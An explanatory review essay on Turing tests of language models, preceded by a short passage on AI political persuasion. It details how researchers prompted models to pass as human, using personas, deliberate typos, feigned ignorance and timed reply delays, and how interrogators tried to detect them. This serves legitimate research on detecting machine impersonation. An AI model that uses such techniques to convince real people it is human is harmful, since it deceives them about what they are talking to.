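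Few of those conversations give a model much chance to change someone's political views. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. With so many conversations, that could still be a lot of people, but those who raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

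People may also resent being approached by a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. In both countries, participants found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner, more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds and more damaging to their trust in the organisation behind it. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. There was no clear difference in their willingness to take part in the conversation itself, the outcome that matters most for the argument about reach. Since participants only imagined being contacted, their answers may not predict what they would do with a real message.

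Repetition might make up for small or fading effects. In the eight-week study, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that effects built up, but the assistant's remarks were brief and infrequent. No participant had an open, argumentative conversation every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated conversations still need testing.

Velez and colleagues point out that even a small shift could decide a close election. A campaign could also benefit without converting its opponents, by using models to get its own supporters to act. Supporters may be more willing to reply to its messages, and the petition experiments suggest that a conversation is most likely to move supporters to act, although signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

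## How does a Turing test of a language model work?

Modern Turing tests still follow the outline that Turing set out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

Turing began with a game played by three people. An interrogator puts questions to a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and must work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing wanted typed answers, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the interrogator couldn't identify the players by their voices.

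Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. This question replaced "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

The interrogator could ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, 105,621, comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would expose it. Experimenters who test language models still use both pauses and deliberate mistakes.

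### A prediction, not a pass mark

Turing also wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Later writers have often treated these figures as the rule for passing. They were a forecast for around the year 2000, separate from the criterion itself, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*

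A pass mark of 70% is also odd, because an interrogator who guesses between two witnesses is right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can often recognise the machine. Turing expected real success to take much longer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said on the radio in 1952 that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand a chance with no questions barred.

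In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human. Many news reports said it had passed the Turing test because it beat the 30% implied by Turing's forecast, although two thirds of the judges were not fooled.

In an introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that the game with the man and the woman sets the standard for passing. If interrogators were wrong in 35% of those games (an invented figure), a machine would have to fool them about 35% of the time to pass. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Turing did not say how long a game should last or how many games to play. He also did not say how to choose the human players or whether to reward them. Every experimenter has had to make these choices, and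 they affect the score.

### Before language models

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in 1966. Users still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. The effect remains a reason to doubt Turing tests, since a machine may do well only because people are easily fooled.

From the early 1990s until about 2019, human judges assessed chatbots in the annual Loebner Prize competition. Its founders offered $100,000 for a program that could fool all four judges, but no entrant ever passed. Critics complained that the contest rewarded ELIZA-style gimmicks and relied on untrained judges who made hasty decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the entrants' progress by 2000 would have disappointed Turing.

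### The first large tests of language models

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs turned the test into an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot running on one of several language models, including GPT-4, and then guessed which it was. Players were right in 68% of games overall. They recognised people 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, mistaking the bot for a person in the other 40% of games against bots.

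A smaller experiment used stricter controls. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 people through Prolific and assigned each at random to be a witness or an interrogator. Each interrogator had one conversation of up to five minutes with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, with about 100 conversations for each type of witness. Interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time, GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%.

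The published version of the study, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds a replication with undergraduates. The students judged GPT-4o, a newer model given the same prompt, to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time.

These are all two-party tests, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and gives a verdict on that witness alone.

### How the design affects the score

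Very short chats probably favour the machine. In the online game, two-minute chats allowed each side four or five messages of at most 100 characters. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that this is too brief to expose weaknesses such as losing coherence over a long conversation. But extra time helps only judges who know how to use it, and the most common approach in the GPT-4 experiment was small talk, which 36% of interrogators tried.

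The choice of judges may matter too. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), which reports an earlier public test, found that people who had played more games, or who knew more about language models, were better at spotting them. Practice may have helped, or people who were good at the game may have kept playing. In the controlled experiment, where everyone played once, people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others, and older people did slightly worse. Judges also don't have to take part in the conversation. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) describes one version in which other people read the transcripts afterwards and another in which AI models do.

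Human witnesses also affect the score, since they may not try to seem human. Many players of the online game imitated a bot for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by people. Opponents still recognised players who used such phrases as human 75% of the time. Players who reused replies they had received from real bots were more successful at passing as bots.

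Payment can give participants a reason to take their roles seriously. In a version of the test with two witnesses, Rahimov and colleagues doubled the fee of both the interrogator and the human witness if the interrogator identified the machine. This fits Turing's rule that the human witness should help the interrogator. Jones and Bergen paid a fee that did not depend on the verdict, so interrogators lost no money by being careless. Rahimov and colleagues also used a short quiz to remove people who had not understood the instructions.

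The model's instructions are at least as important. Jones and Bergen's prompt for GPT-4 described a young, sassy person who types mostly in lowercase, misspells words, swears occasionally and is bad at maths. It also supplied a name, a home city and recent news, because the model's training data ended before the experiment. They had developed the prompt from the most successful of many in their public test.

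Data from the online game suggest why such a character works. Players recognised bots only 52% of the time when the bots were vulgar, compared with 60% overall. They also did worse than usual, at 55%, when somebody commented on spelling, probably because they took mistakes as proof of a human typist, though Jannai and colleagues had told some of their bots to make them.

Rahimov and colleagues object that using invented personalities, slang and artificial delays tests how well a model can deceive rather than how well it can converse. This is a fair objection to using the score as a measure of intelligence. But Turing allowed such methods, saying in 1952 that the machine was permitted "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The test should measure deception when it is used to find out whether people can detect a model that somebody has set up to fool them.

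A model that answers instantly would give itself away, so experimenters slow it down. In the GPT-4 experiment, the software calculated each delay roughly as follows:

delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × characters in the reply + 0.03 × characters in the previous message + thinking time

The second term simulates typing time and the third simulates reading time. The software drew the thinking time at random and slightly varied the 0.3 and the 0.03. A 30-character reply to a 60-character question would take 1 + 9 + 1.8 = 11.8 seconds, plus thinking time. A reply of 300 characters, the maximum, would take more than a minute and a half of a five-minute game. The prompt therefore included an instruction to keep most messages under 30 characters, which also gave interrogators less text to judge.

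Besides hiding the machine's speed, delays can affect an interrogator's verdict in either direction. One interrogator was completely confident that GPT-4 was human because it "took a while" to look up Addis Ababa. Another was equally confident that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies were slow.

Finally, researchers must decide what counts as a pass. Jones and Bergen required that the model's score not be significantly below 50%, and that ELIZA's score be significantly below it, to show that judges were paying attention. GPT-4 met this standard, and would also have met the 30% mark that some people take from Turing's forecast. A stricter standard is that judges should call the machine human as often as they call people human. They called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people human 67% of the time.

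### Ability or leniency?

A machine's score in a two-party test depends on both how well judges can detect it and how willing they are to call anyone human. If judges called 90% of both people and machines human, a machine would score 90%, but the judges would have shown no ability to tell the two apart. If they called 95% of people and 54% of machines human, the machine would have the same score as GPT-4, but the judges would be quite good at detecting it.

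Suspicious jurors cause the opposite problem. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion, Turing described a one-witness version of the test in which a jury judges many times and the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of them. He worried that jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled, so the machine would score zero even if nobody could tell it from a person.

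Comparing the machine's score with the human score deals with both problems. The simplest comparison is to subtract one from the other, which for GPT-4 gives a gap of 67 − 54 = 13 points. Psychologists often use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") instead:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of people that judges call human, and F is the share of machines they call human. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For GPT-4, H is 0.67 and F is 0.54, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34.

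The formula is based on the idea that every witness seems human to some degree. Judges' impressions of people form one bell curve, and their impressions of machines form another. A judge says "human" whenever the impression is above some threshold. Lenient judges have a low threshold, which raises both H and F but doesn't change d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves. A d′ of zero means that judges can't tell people and machines apart, and a negative d′ means that the machines seem more human than the people do.

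The last two columns of the table follow from the published percentages.

| Test and machine | People judged human | Machine judged human | Gap, in points | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online game, various models | 73% | 40% | 33 | 0.87 |
| Public test, GPT-4 with its best prompt | 66% | 50% | 16 | 0.42 |
| Controlled test, ELIZA | 67% | 22% | 45 | 1.21 |
| Controlled test, GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 17 | 0.44 |
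| Controlled test, GPT-4 | 67% | 54% | 13 | 0.34 |
| Student replication, GPT-4o | 71% | 77% | −6 | −0.19 |

These students judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time, so the relevant lead is 6 points over people rather than 27 points over chance. Between the controlled test and the replication, the machine's score rose by 23 points and the human score by only 4, so greater leniency can't explain most of the machine's increase. The newer model or the different judges must account for the rest.

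Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and the human witnesses human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 did not outperform people. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never score above 50%, and that GPT-4's score is therefore a sign of a faulty experiment. Their argument would make sense if judges had called only half of the human witnesses human.

It is less certain that people outperformed GPT-4. Jones and Bergen report a significant difference (P = 0.017), but recalculating from the percentages and numbers of games gives P = 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 0 to 27 percentage points. The reported test statistic matches a comparison between people and GPT-3.5, so the researchers may have reported the wrong comparison. Interrogators may therefore have had a modest ability to recognise GPT-4, or almost none.

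Because each interrogator gave only one verdict, the data also combine verdicts from lenient and suspicious interrogators. Mixing their different thresholds tends to make d′ smaller than it is for a typical interrogator.

### Two witnesses at once

In a two-party test, the verdict also depends on how common the judge thinks machines are. Interrogators in the GPT-4 experiment knew that their partner might be a person or an AI. Three quarters of the witnesses were machines, but interrogators called almost half of all witnesses human, as they might if they assumed an even split. If they had known the true proportion, they would probably have been more suspicious, and GPT-4's score would have fallen even if they were no better at detecting it.

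A three-party test fixes this proportion, known as the base rate, at one person to one machine. Interrogators cannot call both witnesses human, so being generally lenient or suspicious no longer changes the score. They can also ask both witnesses the same question and compare the answers, whereas in a two-party test they can compare the witness only with their own idea of how people write.

If the bell-curve model is right, d′ predicts how a machine would do in this harder test. The interrogator picks whichever witness seems more human, and the chance of picking the real person is

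accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. The √2 is there because the interrogator now has two uncertain impressions to compare. GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 gives an accuracy of about 59%, or a win rate of roughly 41%, well below its 54% in the two-party test. For ELIZA the predicted win rate is 20%, close to the 23% it later scored in three-party tests. The formula ignores any benefit from asking both witnesses the same question, and any cost of dividing five minutes between two conversations.

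Jones and Bergen, who used the three-party form for their 2026 paper, argue that a 50% win rate in it shows that people cannot distinguish a machine from a human, while success in a two-party test shows that they may easily mistake a machine for one. The direct comparison does justify a stronger conclusion than a two-party test, but 50% is an average. The win rate would be the same if half of the interrogators were right every time and the other half were wrong every time.

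The machine's score also depends on the human witness it is compared with, because a witness who is bored or gives one-word answers makes it easier for the machine to pass. In their 2024 paper, Jones and Bergen gave this, along with convenience, as a reason for using only one witness per conversation. But a two-party test doesn't avoid the problem. Separating the machine's ability from the interrogators' leniency requires a human score for comparison, and bored witnesses lower that score too.

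## What did the three-party tests of 2025 and 2026 find?

In three-party tests, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person when the model had a persona prompt. They usually recognised the model when it had no such prompt. Jones and Bergen first reported these results in a March 2025 preprint. The version *PNAS* published in May 2026 adds a replication with longer chats and a newer model.

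### One game

The interrogator saw two panels side by side, one for each witness, in an interface that looked like a messaging app, and wrote first in both. Everyone could send only one message at a time, with a limit of 300 characters per message. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. Software delayed the machine's replies, as in the earlier GPT-4 test.

After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, interrogators chose the witness they thought was human. They rated their confidence on a slider and wrote down their reasons. Nobody told them whether they were right.

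Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The first group was 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit. The second was 158 paid workers from Prolific, with an average age of 39. The two groups together produced 1,023 usable games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, about four from each side.

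### The win rates

Each interrogator faced four of the six machine witnesses. All interrogators faced GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both with the persona prompt. Each also faced one of these two models without the persona, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o without the persona. The versions with a persona therefore played about twice as many games as each of the others.

| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers |
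| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| Llama with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| Llama without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

For GPT-4.5 with the persona, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is 60% to 77% among undergraduates and 68% to 82% among online workers, both well above 50%.

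Llama's result depends on the group. Online workers picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person (confidence interval 57% to 72%), but undergraduates picked it only 45% of the time (36% to 55%). Jones and Bergen count the undergraduate result as a pass because 45% is not significantly below 50%. The data are also compatible with a win rate of 36%, which would mean that students recognised Llama almost two times in three. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, gives a combined 56% for Llama and calls it statistically indistinguishable from people. That figure averages two groups whose rates differ by 19 points, more than chance can easily explain.

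A standard of "not significantly below 50%" is also easier to meet with fewer games. Among online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona met it when it was judged human in 42% of 76 games. With the same percentage over about 110 games, it would have failed. Jones and Bergen allow for this by looking at both groups, and conclude that the models don't robustly pass without the persona.

Undergraduates did better than online workers against all six machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common, such as current slang or where to eat on campus, although the machines' prompt for that group did include the psychology department's class schedule. The persona may also have been more convincing to online workers, though the experiment did not test this. It described a teenager, and students were comparing it with somebody of about the same age. Online workers were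 usually comparing it with somebody older, who may have used less of the slang that the workers associated with a real person.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a bad imitation. They could, since ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, but Jones and Bergen did not give it the persona in these tests, so the result doesn't show that it is a worse imitator than GPT-4.5. In their earlier two-party test, students judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

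### Does the credit belong to the model or to the prompt?

Even the models without a persona had help from a prompt stating that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included the instructions for human participants, a description of the interface and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and writes very short messages.

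Adding this persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 points among undergraduates and 33 among online workers, and Llama's by 19 and 18 points. When both models had the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was still 24 points higher than Llama's among undergraduates and 11 points higher among online workers.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama performed best. They then collected new data, so lucky results in the exploratory study can't have inflated the win rates in the table. But those rates are for a prompt and models selected because they did well, and a model with an average prompt would probably do worse.

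Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the result. Every AI system needs programming or instructions, and people wrote ELIZA's rules too. A model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the persona without written instructions, and Jones and Bergen don't think that would change the conclusion.

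This reply is good if the question is whether people can detect a model that somebody has set up to fool them, because that person can write a prompt. It is less convincing if the test is supposed to measure the model's own understanding of people. Jones and Bergen accept that the models could not easily infer from the simpler prompt how to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

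A newer model may be able to do this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They told the model about the experiment and asked it to write a role prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences incomplete and sometimes forgets details. This character is much like the one Jones and Bergen had devised. In games using this prompt, judges identified the human 17 times, got it wrong 16 times and were undecided three times.

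The researchers still contributed by deciding to ask for a role prompt and by adding an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. ChatGPT 5.2 may also have learned from published accounts of earlier Turing tests in its training data. The experiment had no version with a simpler prompt, so it doesn't show how much the model's own prompt helped.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, suggest that the design of language models may explain why the same model can behave so differently with different prompts. A model's trained weights stay the same whatever it reads, but it also calculates new numbers from the prompt and uses them much as it uses weights. The quantity of these numbers grows in proportion to the prompt's length. On their view, a prompt therefore changes the processing itself. They present this as a possible explanation that the Turing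 test results don't confirm. It applies to any long prompt, so it doesn't explain why a description of an introverted teenager works better than other text.

The human witnesses had no comparable coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving both witnesses this persona would show how much of the model's lead came from it.

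### Do longer chats expose the model?

In the replication, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of 15 minutes each and could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the original study. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to GPT-5 instead.

The table compares these games with the five-minute games of the earlier Prolific group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals by the Wilson method.

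| Machine witness | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (68% to 82%) | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% (51% to 67%) |
| Llama with persona | 65% (57% to 72%) | 56% (48% to 63%) |
| ELIZA | 27% (18% to 39%) | 17% (11% to 26%) |

Interrogators again did no better than chance at telling either model from a person. GPT-5's lead over real people was barely significant (P = 0.05 after correcting for testing two models), so the evidence that interrogators preferred it to real people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5.

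GPT-5's win rate was 16 points lower than GPT-4.5's, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the longer chats or the different model caused this. Llama and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they played at both lengths. Their win rates were 9 and 11 points lower in the longer chats, which is consistent with extra time helping interrogators, although chance could explain either drop.

Other evidence on time is mixed. In the five-minute tests, interrogators were more accurate against Llama in longer games, but accuracy was not significantly related to game length across all the machines. In the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Extra time may help a little, but 15 minutes was not enough for ordinary interrogators to identify the person reliably. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder for the models.

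### Objections to the procedure

Rahimov and colleagues criticised the preprint in May 2025, before the replication. The table lists their main complaints and compares the two versions of the experiment.

| Objection | 5-minute tests | 15-minute replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chats were too short | 8 messages per conversation | 22 messages per conversation |
| ELIZA fooled too many people | 23% of games | 17% of games |
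| Interrogators played repeatedly | 4 games each | 2 games each |
| Participants switched between roles | yes | yes |
| No quiz on the instructions | no quiz | no quiz |
| No bonus for accuracy | no bonus | no bonus |

Rahimov and colleagues contrasted the eight messages with the 14 in their own test. The replication's conversations were longer than both, which answers the first objection.

ELIZA's score is a more serious problem, because it suggests that some interrogators were careless. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming the worst, which is that attentive interrogators always recognised ELIZA and everyone who picked it was guessing. Guessers are right half the time, so a win rate of 23% would mean that 46% of interrogators were guessing. If the same share guessed in games against GPT-4.5, their guesses would account for 23 points of its 73% win rate. The other 50 points would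 have to come from the remaining 54% of interrogators, who would have picked GPT-4.5 over the real person about 93% of the time:

(0.73 − 0.46 × 0.5) / 0.54 ≈ 0.93

Carelessness would therefore have made GPT-4.5's lead look smaller than it was. It could also have hidden some ability to recognise Llama, but not much, since the same calculation lowers Llama's win rate among undergraduates only from 45% to 43%. The calculation also assumes too much carelessness, because many people who picked ELIZA gave a reason, such as that an AI would not be so rude.

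Rahimov and colleagues also worry that interrogators who have spotted one machine will look for the same behaviour in the next game and miss a different model. They add that accuracy fell over successive games, which they consider a sign of a faulty test. Jones and Bergen found a significant relationship between accuracy and the number of games played among online workers, but not among undergraduates. Interrogators who aren't told whether they were right can't learn from their mistakes and may get tired, so a decline is not very surprising.

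The replication halved the number of games per interrogator but did not remove the problem. Counting only each person's first game as interrogator would remove it but leave a much smaller sample. Jones and Bergen have published the anonymised transcripts, and other researchers are using them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, uses 557 pairs of conversations from the study to test how well models do as judges.

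Two objections remain. Participants switched between trying to expose a machine and trying to seem human, and Rahimov and colleagues think that giving them both sets of instructions together could have caused confusion. Participants were also not paid for correct answers, and Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments test incentives. A bonus might lead interrogators to ask harder questions and human witnesses to make more effort. But to change the result for GPT-4.5, it would have to change the minds of interrogators who compared the two witnesses and judged the machine to be the human, as well as making those who were guessing pay more attention.

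Rahimov and colleagues used a quiz and a bonus in their own three-party test, and interrogators correctly identified a model with a human-like persona in 22 of 31 games. But that model was a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), while the Llama that Jones and Bergen tested has 405 billion. So the result can't show whether the same precautions would help interrogators identify a much more capable model.

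Another critic, the philosopher Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, argued in January 2025 that nobody had yet run a "minimally serious" Turing test. He held that a valid test needed, among other things, three parties and at least five minutes. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, replied that Turing had mentioned five minutes as a limit, not a minimum, and defended Jones and Bergen's tests as valid. By Giunti's own standard, a machine passes if interrogators are at least as likely to call it human as to call a person human, which in a three-party test means a win rate of at least 50%. Giunti concluded that GPT-4.5's result, if confirmed, would be the first experimental demonstration of a machine meeting that standard. Many of the original games did not meet Restrepo Echavarría's five-minute minimum because interrogators could end them early, but the games in the replication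 do.

### Other languages, newer models and voice

Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish to be difficult for a model because training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal language. They predicted in their preregistration that judges would recognise ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance. The judges did not, partly because they often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

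Sessions had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges spent only part of that time questioning the witnesses, because they were also answering someone else's questions on the same screen. They typically asked about five questions. They sent each question to both witnesses, compared the two answers and gave a provisional verdict before asking the next.

With only 36 games, the test could easily have missed a real ability to recognise the model. Judges were right in 17 of the 33 games in which they reached a decision, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 67%. The test did not include ELIZA or another weak chatbot to check whether these judges could catch a poor imitation. Matching the length of the human's answer may also have helped the model, although it prevented judges from identifying the machine just because it wrote too much.

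Wellyanto and colleagues tested an AI system that impersonated a specific author, which should be harder than imitating people in general. Interrogators picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. The interval for that rate runs from 43% to 82%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and fairly good detection. The *Turing Hotel* test put 17 people and 19 models together in group discussions in which every participant was both judge and witness. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that people and models were sometimes hard to tell apart, but that the people still left recognisable traces.

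People can recognise GPT-5 more easily in some kinds of writing than in others. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. When the task was to find the model's answer, d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When the task was to find the human answer, d′ was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5. People did better than chance against both models, but worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. They could not ask follow-up questions, and explaining a story is a different task from imitating a teenager in a chat.

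Machines did much worse in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including products from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies. Volunteers recorded conversations with them, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. Then 397 people listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. They judged the systems human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

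The systems failed even though the task had been made easier for them. The researchers gave some systems a human role to play, discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which machines could not yet imitate. The systems scored close to people on logic and on remembering what the other speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and emotional expression, which a text-only test can't measure. The judgments date from September 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well the voice systems of late 2026 would do.

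## When can people tell the model from the person?

Interrogators almost always recognised the model in two text-based, three-party tests. Both tests used versions of GPT-4, which is older than any model that has passed.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tried to follow Turing's description closely. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each interrogator used two laptops, one connected to a human witness in another room and the other to GPT-4 Turbo. There was no time limit. Interrogators gave their verdict by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Everyone practised with the software first and took part in only one game. The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from these games because Turing had said that interrogators should not be experts on machines.

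Interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the model in 36 of 37 games, or 97% (95% confidence interval 88% to 100%). The researchers also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, and interrogators were right in 16 of them, or 43% (28% to 59%). GPT-4 Turbo fooled interrogators far less often than the man did, so it did not meet Copeland's standard for passing, which is to fool them as often as the man does.

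Restrepo Echavarría, the philosopher who had dismissed earlier Turing tests as not serious, ran the other test. According to Rahimov and colleagues, it consisted of ten games over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Somebody guessing would get at least nine right with a probability of 11/1,024, or 1.07%. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with only ten games the confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy is wide, from 60% to 98%.

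### Was it the time?

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why models did well in other tests. Their own games against the model had a median length of 12 minutes, compared with the usual five. Only four of these games ended within five minutes, and the interrogators were right in all four. The researchers found no effect of duration on accuracy, but interrogators made only one mistake in the 37 games against the model, so an effect in those games would have been very hard to detect.

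Results from other tests also count against this explanation. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games were longer than the typical game at Canterbury, yet interrogators still could not recognise the models with a persona. The Finnish judges had no time limit. Conversely, San Diego undergraduates picked the real person over GPT-4o without a persona within five minutes in 83% of games.

The instructions are a more likely cause. The Canterbury prompt instructed GPT-4 Turbo to answer "in formal language" but, oddly, to make frequent grammatical errors. It also instructed the model to keep to two sentences, seldom ask questions and wait before answering, though a language model can't wait unless the software around it adds the delay. Jones and Bergen's persona, by contrast, used slang and wrote very short messages. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators said they had recognised ChatGPT-4 because its answers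 were more intelligent than the person's. Instructing the model to admit ignorance can hide that difference too.

The Canterbury interrogators belonged to the same university as the human witnesses, so they could talk about places and people both groups knew. A better prompt might not remove that advantage. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a persona prompt and a recent model, so we can't say how much each difference contributed. Temtsin and colleagues thought their result might extend to other language models, and that testing again might not be worthwhile until several more versions had appeared. The results for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 suggest that it does not extend to newer models with suitable prompts.

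### Changing the test and keeping the model

Rahimov and colleagues tested the same small Llama model in two ways. In the simple version, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a person or a machine. In the enhanced version, they chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes and said which was which. The table shows how often they were right.

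| Llama with 1 billion parameters | Simple test | Enhanced test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a human-like persona | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |
| Without a persona | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |

The enhanced test raised accuracy by about 25 points whether or not the model had a persona. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers used the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the type of test made no difference:

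χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the simple test, c and d are the same for the enhanced test, and N is the total. Without the persona, this gives

χ² = 70 × (28 × 2 − 13 × 27)² / (41 × 29 × 55 × 15) ≈ 6.2

and with the persona it gives about 5.2. The paper prints 4.97 and 6.21 instead, so its statistics do not match its own counts. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion. If the type of test made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and both corrected values are higher than that.

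The enhanced test gave participants more time, a real person for comparison, a bonus for the right answer, a quiz on the instructions and a human witness who was paid to help. Any of these changes could explain the higher accuracy, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The two scores also measure different things, because every partner in the simple test was a machine, though participants did not know this. The 44% score means that most participants called the model human, but without human partners we can't tell how often they would have called a person human.

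A persona lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in both tests, even with such a small model. An experiment that added one feature at a time, with a much more capable model, would show which precautions are worth taking.

### What do good interrogators ask?

Jones and Bergen classified what interrogators did in their five-minute games. In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk, asking about the witness's day or job. In 50%, they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tested the witness's sense of humour. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

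Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions, but few did either. They tended to be least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences such as being in love, perhaps because models have learned from a great deal of text on these subjects.

These are correlations, and Jones and Bergen point out that people who try unusual approaches may be better judges. Interrogators may also try an approach because they already suspect one of the witnesses. The averages combine all six machines, so an approach that exposes ELIZA could look effective even if it doesn't work on GPT-4.5.

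Undergraduates asked more questions about logic and maths, while online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. Undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the approaches, so the difference in approach doesn't explain why they were better judges.

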